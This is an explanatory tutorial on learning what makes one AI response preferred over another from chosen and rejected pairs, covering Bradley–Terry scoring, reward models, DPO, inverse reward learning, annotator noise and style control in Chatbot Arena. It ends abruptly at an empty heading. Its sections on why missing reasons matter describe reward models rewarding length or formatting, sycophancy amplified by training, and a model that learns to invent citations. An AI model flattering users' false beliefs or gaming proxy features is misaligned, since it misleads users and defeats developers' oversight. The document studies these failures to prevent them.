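# How to learn what makes one AI response preferred over another from chosen and rejected pairs

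## What a preference pair records and what it leaves out

Developers of AI assistants train their language models partly on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as a preference pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of steering a language model towards answers that people prefer, uses collections of these pairs. Comparisons are appealing largely because they are easy to make. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater who cannot decide whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still pick the better of two with confidence. But the pair records only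 which response the rater chose, not why.

Suppose the prompt is "Why do onions make people cry?" Response A is 250 words long, explains the chemistry in five bullet points and cites a journal article. Response B is one plain sentence explaining that cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes. The annotator chooses A. They may have wanted the chemistry, taken the length as a sign of effort, found the bullet points easy to scan, or trusted the citation without opening it. They may even have disliked the bullet points but chosen A anyway. The label is the same in each case because it records only that the annotator chose A over B.

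Real pairs have the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues reproduce one from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with many different language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Zuma had left office in 2018, so accuracy is the obvious reason, but the second answer was also longer, more formal and more hedged. A human reader discounts those other differences using background knowledge that the pair does not contain. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably likes small classes, and nobody would assume the choice was based on alphabetical order. The standard statistical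 model of preferences does not include this background knowledge, so it treats every difference it can represent as an equally plausible cause.

### How the pairs come about

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three steps. Someone supplies a prompt p, a source (usually one or more language models) produces two responses r_A and r_B, and a judge, usually a person, supplies a label y. The probability of any one record is then

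Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p).

The choice of prompts limits what we can learn, because some preferences matter only for some requests. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for instance, released 6,858 website comparisons from users who prompted two hidden models and voted for the site they liked better. An analyst could learn a lot from those votes about web pages, but almost nothing about how an assistant should decline a dangerous request. Filtering narrows the evidence further. The same dataset leaves out ties, as well as pairs whose outputs differed by less than 5% of their characters. Removing ties discards the most direct evidence that users had no clear preference.

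A preference pair records a choice between only the responses the annotator was shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want religious comfort and others a secular reply, but if the model rarely produces both, annotators rarely get to choose between them. To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave everyday prompts to 21 language models and sampled four responses at a time. On average, only 15% of these sets contained at least one response that leaned towards traditional or religious values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. Their survey of 15,000 people in five countries found far more variety in what people wanted. When they instead asked a single model to write four responses representing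 "diverse values", the two figures rose to 60% and 53%, a larger improvement than they got from using more models or sampling with more randomness.

*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn about format or crude refusals from the pairs but little about subtle truthfulness.

The annotators who label each pair work under instructions and time pressure, and reasonable annotators disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may mistake length for helpfulness or reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. Asking annotators for their reasons may help, and Zhang and colleagues collected written explanations for 44% of the annotations in their dataset, Community Alignment. But it is unclear how far to trust such explanations, so they need checking too. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment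 in which 50 participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified each choice on a separate page. On 200 trials, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some justifications could still be traced to the original choice, and failing to notice a swap does not prove that a participant had no real reason for the first choice.

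Some labels involve no judgement of the responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of training on weak data, took responses from two sizes of the same model and marked the larger model's as chosen. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tried a similar recipe on reasoning problems, marking a 7-billion-parameter model's responses as chosen over a 3-billion-parameter model's. Training on those pairs improved reasoning about as much as training on a stronger model's output with correct answers chosen over incorrect ones. "Chosen" in such a dataset means only that the larger model wrote the response, so any feature that separates the two models will predict the label.

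### Measurable and expressed preferences

A feature is a property of a response that an analyst can name and score, such as word count, use of citations or hedging tone. The feature difference is one response's score minus the other's. Movva and colleagues use these differences to distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that varies between the two responses often enough for the dataset to show a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature whose difference predicts which response was chosen.

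Take an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs. Both responses are polite in every pair, so the difference in politeness is always zero, and the dataset holds no evidence about politeness however much the annotators care about it. In 400 pairs exactly one response has a citation, and annotators choose that response 260 times, or 65% of the time. A preference about citations is both measurable and expressed. In another 300 pairs exactly one response uses emoji, and it wins 150 times. Emoji are measurable, but the dataset expresses no overall preference about them. (Half the annotators may love emoji and half detest them, which an average would hide.)

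Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can look for them before paying for any labels, and generate different responses if something important never varies. Expressed preferences require labels and are easier to misread. The 65% for citations may reflect a liking for sources, or a liking for thorough answers, which contain more citations. In the second case, the citation is a proxy feature, one that predicts the label because it accompanies what people value.

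### From choices to scores

To train on pairs, developers need a rule that connects a choice to some underlying quantity. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) stresses that real comparisons may violate it.

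The pair in the onion example doesn't record the reason for the preference. Suppose A is 200 words longer than B and has one more citation. A scoring rule that gives 1 point per citation and ignores length puts A ahead by 1 point. So does a rule that gives half a point per 100 words and ignores citations. Both give A a 73% chance of winning. Pairs in which the longer response doesn't have more citations can help to distinguish the two rules, though no number of comparisons can settle everything.

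Developers train a reward model on preference pairs to give each response a single score, without reasons for it. They commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole network using the Bradley–Terry formula until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. They then use these scores in place of annotators' judgments to train the policy, which is the language model they want to improve. The policy produces responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely while a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started.

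Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In place of the reward model's score, it uses β × log(π / π_ref), where π is the policy's probability of producing the response, π_ref is the starting model's probability of producing it, and β is a constant set by the developer. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the chosen response scores higher by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 53%. Training raises that probability. DPO therefore still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and any reasons it learns for the choices are in the policy itself, where they are harder to see than in a separate reward model.

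An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score responses or choose between them. In the pairwise form, it predicts which of two responses to a prompt a person would prefer. Judges are cheap to use, can label new pairs, and can write a rationale on request, though the rationale needs checking as much as a person's does. Wu also told fifteen judges, falsely, that they had picked the other response. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when the conversation included its earlier reasoning and 51.7% of the time when the conversation included only the choice. For most of the other judges, the rate differed much less between the two conditions.

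A rubric states the reasons for a judgment before the judgment is made. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, written so that an evaluator can check each one separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns such a list into a training signal. An LLM judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one of each, a response that misses only the important criterion earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65, and the judge's answers show why. The criteria may not match what people actually wanted, and preference pairs are one way to check.

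### Why the missing reason matters

Training can reinforce any feature that predicts the label, whether or not we want it to. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. Gunjal and colleagues list response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the things reward models tend to overfit. Wu found signs of the problem even after swapping half the labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn about preference. The resulting reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels.

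Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, shows how training can amplify a small bias in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if the labels favour agreement strongly enough, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average, and optimization then shifts the policy towards them.

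Suppose, as an idealized case, that a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its responses, and that the reward model scores each of those exactly 1 point above each response that corrects the user. At the optimum of the training objective, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the total is 1. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimization, which is not its role in DPO.) At β = 1, the share of responses endorsing the false belief rises from 30% to 54%. If the share started at 1%, it would end below 3%, so the harm depends on the starting model as well as on the labels. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

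A developer who wants to prevent this has to work backwards from the choices. This is a form of inverse reward learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed choices, but here people must also be able to read the result. The developer first needs candidate features, either named in advance and measured or discovered in the data, and then tests whether each feature explains the choices or merely correlates with something that does. It makes sense to write a feature into a rubric, build it into a reward model or correct for it in training only after that test. A developer who skips it may write a rubric that awards points for citations because citations predicted the label, and then train a model that invents citations.

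## What comparisons can reveal about the reward behind them

Researchers were inferring rewards from behaviour long before they trained chatbots. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) considered an agent that moves between situations by taking actions. An observer watches the agent, assumes it acts optimally, and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best ones available. This is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for the behaviour.

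Suppose a taxi driver always takes the ring road from the airport. She might want to save time, avoid traffic lights or charge for the extra miles. A reward of zero for every route also fits, because it makes all routes equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Later, maximum-entropy methods selected the reward that adds the fewest assumptions. Both rules produce a single answer without adding any evidence about the driver.

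For some purposes this doesn't matter. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a machine can perform almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's reward function. That is enough for building a self-driving taxi. But someone writing a rubric needs the reason for the choice, which usually takes observations under new conditions to find. For example, if the driver still takes the ring road when it is jammed, she probably isn't trying to save time. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for a common model of noisy behaviour, observing the same reward at work in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

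With preference pairs, researchers infer the reward from choices between two options instead of from an observed sequence of actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from such comparisons as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning. The problem is also simpler for a chatbot, because researchers can treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. The degeneracy remains, though, because many different rewards can explain the same choices.

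### From feature differences to weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. For a prompt x and a response y,

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_kφ_k(x, y),

where each φ is a feature's score and each w is its weight. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two responses' rewards. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

P(A over B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_kd_k),

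where d₁ is the difference between A and B on the first feature, and so on. As Liu and colleagues point out, this is a logistic regression on feature differences. Logistic regression is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers, and here the fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. (The regression has no constant term. A constant would give response A an advantage just for being listed first.)

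Each weight is the change in the log odds of winning for one extra unit of the feature. In the previous section's invented dataset, a response with the only citation in its pair won 65% of the time. If nothing else differed, the weight on citations would be log(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62. Responses with emoji won half the time, so the weight on emoji would be zero.

An ordinary reward model does much the same thing with features that nobody has named. Its last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a set of weights. Liu and colleagues note that the list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Feature extraction replaces those numbers with inputs that people can read, and inverse reward learning estimates their weights. The quality of those estimates depends on which features are included. If annotators care about accuracy but nobody has measured it, a proxy feature such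 as citations gets some of the weight that belongs to accuracy.

### What the labels cannot settle

Predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores in a pair, so we could add 5 points to every response to the onion prompt only, and no prediction would change. We therefore can't conclude that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. A feature that never differs within a pair, such as politeness in the invented dataset, could have a weight of 0, 10 or −10 without changing the fit.

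A subtler problem is that comparisons can't separate the effects of features that always move together. Suppose length and citations are measured in standardised units, so that a typical difference in either counts as 1, and in every pair one response is one unit higher on both. The feature difference is always (1, 1). If the longer response wins 73% of the time, the regression can determine that the two weights add up to 1, but not how to divide that total between length and citations.

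| Weights (length, citations) | Longer response, more citations: (1, 1) | Longer response, fewer citations: (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| (3, −2) | 73% | 99% |

The last row describes annotators who love length and dislike citations, and it fits the original data as well as the other rows do. Collecting more (1, 1) pairs would not rule it out, but collecting pairs in which the longer response has fewer citations could, because the rows imply different win rates for the longer response in those pairs. If the longer response wins 60% of them, the length weight exceeds the citation weight by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Since the two weights add up to 1, the length weight must be about 0.7 and the citation weight about 0.3.

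In real data, features usually move together often but not always, so the weights are identifiable in principle but poorly estimated. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and a developer has 1,000 labelled pairs, only 10 of them of the (1, −1) kind. The standard error on the length weight is then about 0.32, too large to distinguish 0.5 from zero. If 50 of the 1,000 pairs were of that kind, it would fall to 0.15, and with 500 it would fall to 0.07. Adding 9,000 pairs of the common kind to the original 1,000 would leave it at 0.32.

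Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated people choosing routes through Shanghai's road network and modelled each traveller's reward as a weighted sum of several values. Correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

So far the example has assumed that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Pukdee and colleagues worked out when this is true of a dataset. For each prompt, we must be able to give every response a positive number so that the odds in any comparison are the ratio of the two numbers. If A has 6, B has 2 and C has 1, then A beats B at 3 to 1, B beats C at 2 to 1, and A must beat C at 6 to 1. The first two odds determine the third, but people's actual choices may not match it.

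They also found that preferences always follow a Bradley–Terry model when, for each prompt, the chosen response is drawn from one source and the rejected response is drawn independently from another. A response's score is then log(p₊ / p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the "chosen" and "rejected" sources would produce it.

A Bradley–Terry model can fit comparisons perfectly even when no one expressed a preference, so a good fit is no evidence that the reward describes what people value. In some datasets, for example, "chosen" means only that a larger model wrote the response. Suppose the larger model cites a source in half of its responses and the smaller model in a fifth, and the two models don't otherwise differ. Only the chosen response has a citation in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of pairs, and only the rejected response has one in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The response with a citation is therefore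 the chosen one in 80% of the pairs where citations differ, and a Bradley–Terry model fits these data perfectly with a weight of 1.39 on citations.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when someone has made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent. But independence is sufficient for the model to fit, not necessary, so edited pairs can still follow it. They are also one of the few practical ways to separate the effects of different features, using a method covered in a later section.

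When the data don't follow any Bradley–Terry model, the fitting procedure still returns scores. With enough data, and a flexible enough scoring function, it returns the closest Bradley–Terry model as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one comparison, if people choose A with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when the prediction is right, and it grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong. If people split evenly, the divergence is 0.02 for a prediction of 60% and 0.36 for a prediction of 86%. Fitting minimises the average divergence over all comparisons, weighted by how often each occurs in the dataset.

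Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 67% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. No set of scores can produce all three results. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison, the closest model predicts 61%, 53% and 64%, all of which are wrong. If A and C were rarely compared, the model would predict about 75%, 67% and 86%. The inferred reward therefore depends on how often each pair is compared, even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

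Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They made one set of preferences that followed a Bradley–Terry model and another that didn't, but whose closest Bradley–Terry model was the same one. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second, because more data can't remove the error that comes from the form of the model.

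### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is right, it learns much faster from some datasets than others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two reasons. One is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. If the gap is 2 and the model's estimate of it is off by 1, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but the same error could reverse the order if the gap is 0.5. To isolate this effect, they spaced the scores of a set of responses evenly while keeping the responses in the same order. The model then learned the order more accurately than it had with the original scores, especially from small samples.

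Connectivity measures how well the comparisons distinguish between rival scoring rules. It is low when two rules make nearly the same predictions on every training pair but different predictions about the responses the developer will care about later. The developer then can't tell from the labels which rule to use. When the scoring rule is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the variance of the combination of features that varies least.

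In the length-and-citations example, the combination that varies least is length minus citations. If the two features are uncorrelated in the responses that matter later, connectivity is twice the share of (1, −1) pairs, as long as that share is at most half. Connectivity is therefore 0 with no such pairs, 0.1 when they make up 5% of the data, and 1 when they make up half. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that is inversely proportional to connectivity, so at the same sample size the bound is roughly ten times as large for the 5% dataset as for the balanced one.

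They also measured both quantities on real data. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four models on held-out comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

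The low connectivity of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF makes sense because they emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, and the pattern isn't perfect, because PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback was also tested on its own kind of data, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than people.

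### Checking an inferred reward against a known one

It is hard to tell whether a reward inferred from human preferences is correct, because the true reward is unknown. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Learning from Failures* by starting with a reward they knew. They trained small language models (135 million to 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they gave the original and detoxified models the same prompts and marked the detoxified model's response as chosen. This produced 20,000 pairs for each model family, from which they tried to recover the classifier's reward.

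Standard methods treat every pair alike. Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Patel and colleagues, concentrates on "failures", the pairs whose two responses the current reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. It adds a second scoring component that trains only on failures and must score the chosen response above the rejected one by a wider margin. The version that needs no outside labels starts by treating 20% of the pairs as failures and reduces that share to zero over 100 rounds.

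The argument for doing this is geometric. Each pair rules out the weights that would put the wrong response ahead, and requiring a wider margin on some pairs rules out more. Patel and colleagues prove that this shrinks the set of remaining rewards. But a smaller set is better only if it still contains the true reward. If an annotator misclicked, the pair will look like a failure, and the method will prioritize fitting the mistake.

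The method did predict better. With the maximum-entropy objective, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 0.760 to 0.802. Of 10,000 held-out examples, only this method was right on 1,001, and only the standard method was right on 457. Detoxifying a model again with the inferred rewards left about 6% of its outputs toxic, compared with 9% using a standard inferred reward and 4% using the original classifier.

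Patel and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using STARC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences in scale and starting point. In their results table, the version without outside labels was further from the true reward than the standard method, although their text says it had the lowest error. Its distance was 0.822 against 0.709 with the maximum-entropy objective, and 0.850 against 0.686 with the maximum-margin objective. Only the versions that used true toxicity labels to find failures came closer than the standard methods, at 0.628 and 0.669. So the reward that predicted the pairs best was further from the true reward than the one it replaced, which a developer who checks only accuracy on held-out pairs would not notice.

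### How people choose

An inferred reward also depends on what we assume about the person choosing. The simplest addition to the Bradley–Terry model is a number β for how consistently the annotator follows their preferences:

P(A over B) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B)).

A reward gap of 1 with β = 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward response, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. So we can't tell from the labels whether an annotator is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one. If β is the same for every pair, this does little harm, because all the weights scale together and their ratios stay the same.

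Some noise in annotators' choices helps us measure how strong their preferences are. If the response with a citation won 400 pairs out of 400, we would know that annotators liked citations but not how much, and the best-fitting weight would be infinite. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found a similar contrast when they studied repeated actions, rather than pairs, by a person still learning what they like. If we know only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, we can learn to identify their best option, but no method can guarantee recovering the full reward. If the person instead chooses noisily in a known way, with better options more likely, and their own estimates of the reward improve over time, we can recover the reward up to a constant by counting how often they choose each option.

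Problems arise when β varies from pair to pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, notes that a comparison can be hard because the responses are about equally good or because the difference between them is hidden. Suppose one response cites a real study and the other cites an invented one. Anyone who looked up the studies would strongly prefer the first response, but annotators who don't check may split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model treats that split as evidence that the responses are equally good.

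Labels on hidden differences also contain much less information. Suppose the true gap is 1 and we want to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 labels when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1. Annotators can see length or formatting at a glance, while checking a fact takes effort. If they attend fully to length and barely to accuracy, the regression will put too much weight on length, even if every annotator believes accuracy matters more.

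Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, so the majority is right in every comparison. Yet if each comparison is equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. A better fitting method can't solve this, because the same choices are consistent with many combinations of reward, attention and habit (such as a tendency to pick the first response).

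Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers. If each model had a single underlying score, the results should be consistent around any loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, apart from sampling noise. Across 32 models and 15,001 votes, the inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The practical effect was small, about 0.003 bits of information lost per comparison, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling different prompts and voters could also produce such inconsistencies, so the result doesn't show that inattention caused them.

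Differences between annotators can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of the annotators give citations a weight of 3 and the other half don't care about them. When one response has an extra citation, the first group picks it 95% of the time and the second group 50%, which averages to 73%. A regression on these choices would give a weight of about 1, which matches neither group and predicts poorly. With two extra citations, a weight of 1 implies that the response will win 88% of the time, but these annotators would choose it only 75% of the time.

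Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and found that β varied sixfold between them. The task has a right answer, which makes β measurable. Judging chatbot answers is a different task, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to differ less at it.

Sometimes an annotator can't rank two responses. One answer about onions may be clearer and the other more thorough, and the annotator may not know how to weigh one quality against the other. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from indifference, where the two responses are equally good. They argue that developers should keep such pairs because they show where two objectives conflict. Their model gives each response several scores instead of one and lets annotators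 answer "incomparable". This makes fitting harder, because they prove that no model of this kind can both behave sensibly at the extremes and keep the convex loss that makes ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting reliable.

### Choosing which pairs to collect

Before paying for labels, a developer can score the features on a sample of pairs and compute the covariance matrix of the differences in scores within each pair. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the combination of features whose difference varies least across pairs, and the eigenvalue is the variance of that difference. If the combination is length minus citations, the developer should look for pairs that match a long answer without sources against a short answer with them. Language models may rarely produce such pairs by themselves, so someone may have to request or write them.

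The safety datasets' results on UltraFeedback suggest that the pairs should also resemble the comparisons the reward model will later be used for. Large numbers of very easy or very hard pairs are a poor choice. When Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses in a simulation, connectivity fell at both extremes, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and raising it helped only when the margins were already large enough.

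When differences are hard to see, giving annotators more time or tools for checking claims helps more than collecting additional pairs. Developers could also record how long each decision takes. In the tilted-bar task, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, so timing helped reveal the size of the gap in a way that a single choice didn't. A long pause over two chatbot answers is harder to interpret because the annotator may just be reading.

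It also helps to store an anonymous identifier for each annotator and to have several people label some of the same pairs. Without the identifiers, a developer can't tell whether the 73% in the citation example means that everyone likes citations a little or that half the annotators like them a lot.

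## Measuring features named in advance: length, formatting, factual markers and tone

A regression on feature differences can only use features that somebody has scored. The most direct approach is to write a list of them. A developer who suspects that annotators reward length, bullet points, citations and a confident tone can score every response on each of these, then see which scores predict the recorded choices. The procedure has six steps:

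1. List the candidate features.
2. Score both responses in every pair on each feature.
3. Subtract one response's score from the other's.
4. Put the differences on a common scale.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the choice from the differences.
6. Report each weight with an interval that shows how precisely the data determine it.

The list of features can come from reading a few hundred pairs, from users' complaints or from earlier studies. A language model can also suggest features. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked Claude 2 for ideas and merged those with similar meanings, which left 24. It is best to fix the list before looking at the labels, because anyone who tries enough features will find one that predicts the choices by coincidence.

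### Scoring the responses

Code can count some features. Others need an LLM judge.

| Feature | How to score it | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) | Whether the extra text adds anything |
| Headings, bold text, lists | Count the symbols that produce them | Whether the layout suits the request |
| Links and citations | Count web addresses and references | Whether the source exists and supports the claim |
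| Numbers | Count figures and dates | Whether they are right |
| Hedging | Count words such as "perhaps" and "probably" | Whether the doubt is justified |
| Warmth, confidence | Ask a judge which response is warmer or more assertive | Whether the judge simply liked one response more |
| Agreement with the user | Ask a judge which response fits the user's beliefs better | Whether the user is right |

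Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 a separate question about each feature, such as which response was more polite, and allowed "about the same" as an answer. They converted each answer to a feature difference of +1, −1 or 0. They also checked labels by hand and got similar results when they used Claude 2 instead.

People can score these features too, but their overall opinion of a response tends to affect the scores. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark responses for ten types of error. They sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these responses down for factual errors, even though an irrelevant response should be no less factually accurate than usual. Looking for errors also made people's overall ratings follow the errors more closely than the ratings of people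 who hadn't looked for them. It is therefore safer to have one group choose between responses and another score the features. An LLM judge could make the same mistake, so it shouldn't see which response the annotator chose.

### From scores to weights

A difference of 20 tokens is large if one answer has 20 tokens and the other has 40, but trivial if they have 500 and 520. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group behind the comparison site Chatbot Arena, handles this by dividing the difference by the total:

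(score_A − score_B) / (score_A + score_B).

This gives a gap of 0.33 for the short answers and 0.02 for the long ones. The formula is less informative for rare features. If only one response has headings, the gap is 1 whether it has one heading or ten. (If neither has any, the formula divides zero by zero, and the developer should enter a gap of zero.)

The next step is to divide each gap by its standard deviation across the dataset, so that each weight describes the effect of a typical difference. Suppose response A has 300 tokens and response B has 200. The gap is (300 − 200) / (300 + 200) = 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.25, A is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 standard deviations longer. With a weight of 0.25 on length, this adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to A's side of the Bradley–Terry formula. If the responses are otherwise evenly matched, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to σ(0.2), or about 55%.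 If A's chance would otherwise be 80%, it rises to 83%.

Studies report feature weights in different units, which are easy to confuse. A weight of 0.25 multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.25, or 1.28, for each standard deviation increase in the feature. That raises the odds by 28%, but it raises the chance of winning an even contest only from 50% to 56%.

The bootstrap is a common way to get the intervals. The developer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original pairs, with replacement, refits the regression, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting weights form the interval. If some annotators labelled many pairs, the developer should resample annotators instead of pairs, because 100 choices by one person are weaker evidence about people in general than 100 choices by different people. Long lists of features also need a correction for multiple tests,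 because with 20 irrelevant features we would expect one to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, with one strength score for each language model. A model could rank highly because its answers are good, or because they are long and neatly laid out. LMSYS tried to separate the two by adding style features to the same regression:

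P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ_kz_k).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, each z is the standardised difference between the answers on one style feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. LMSYS wanted the β values to rank models after adjusting for style, but the γ values are the ones needed to study preferences.

The adjustment changed the ranking noticeably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The style weights also depended on which other features were in the regression:

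| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Lists look fairly important in a regression that omits length, but adding length cuts their weight by 72%. Adding formatting cuts the weight on length by only 7%. Lists probably lose so much weight because long answers contain more of them, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to lists.

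The same method works for tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), adds the number of emoji and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also tend to be better, which the regression can't rule out.

### What the French votes show

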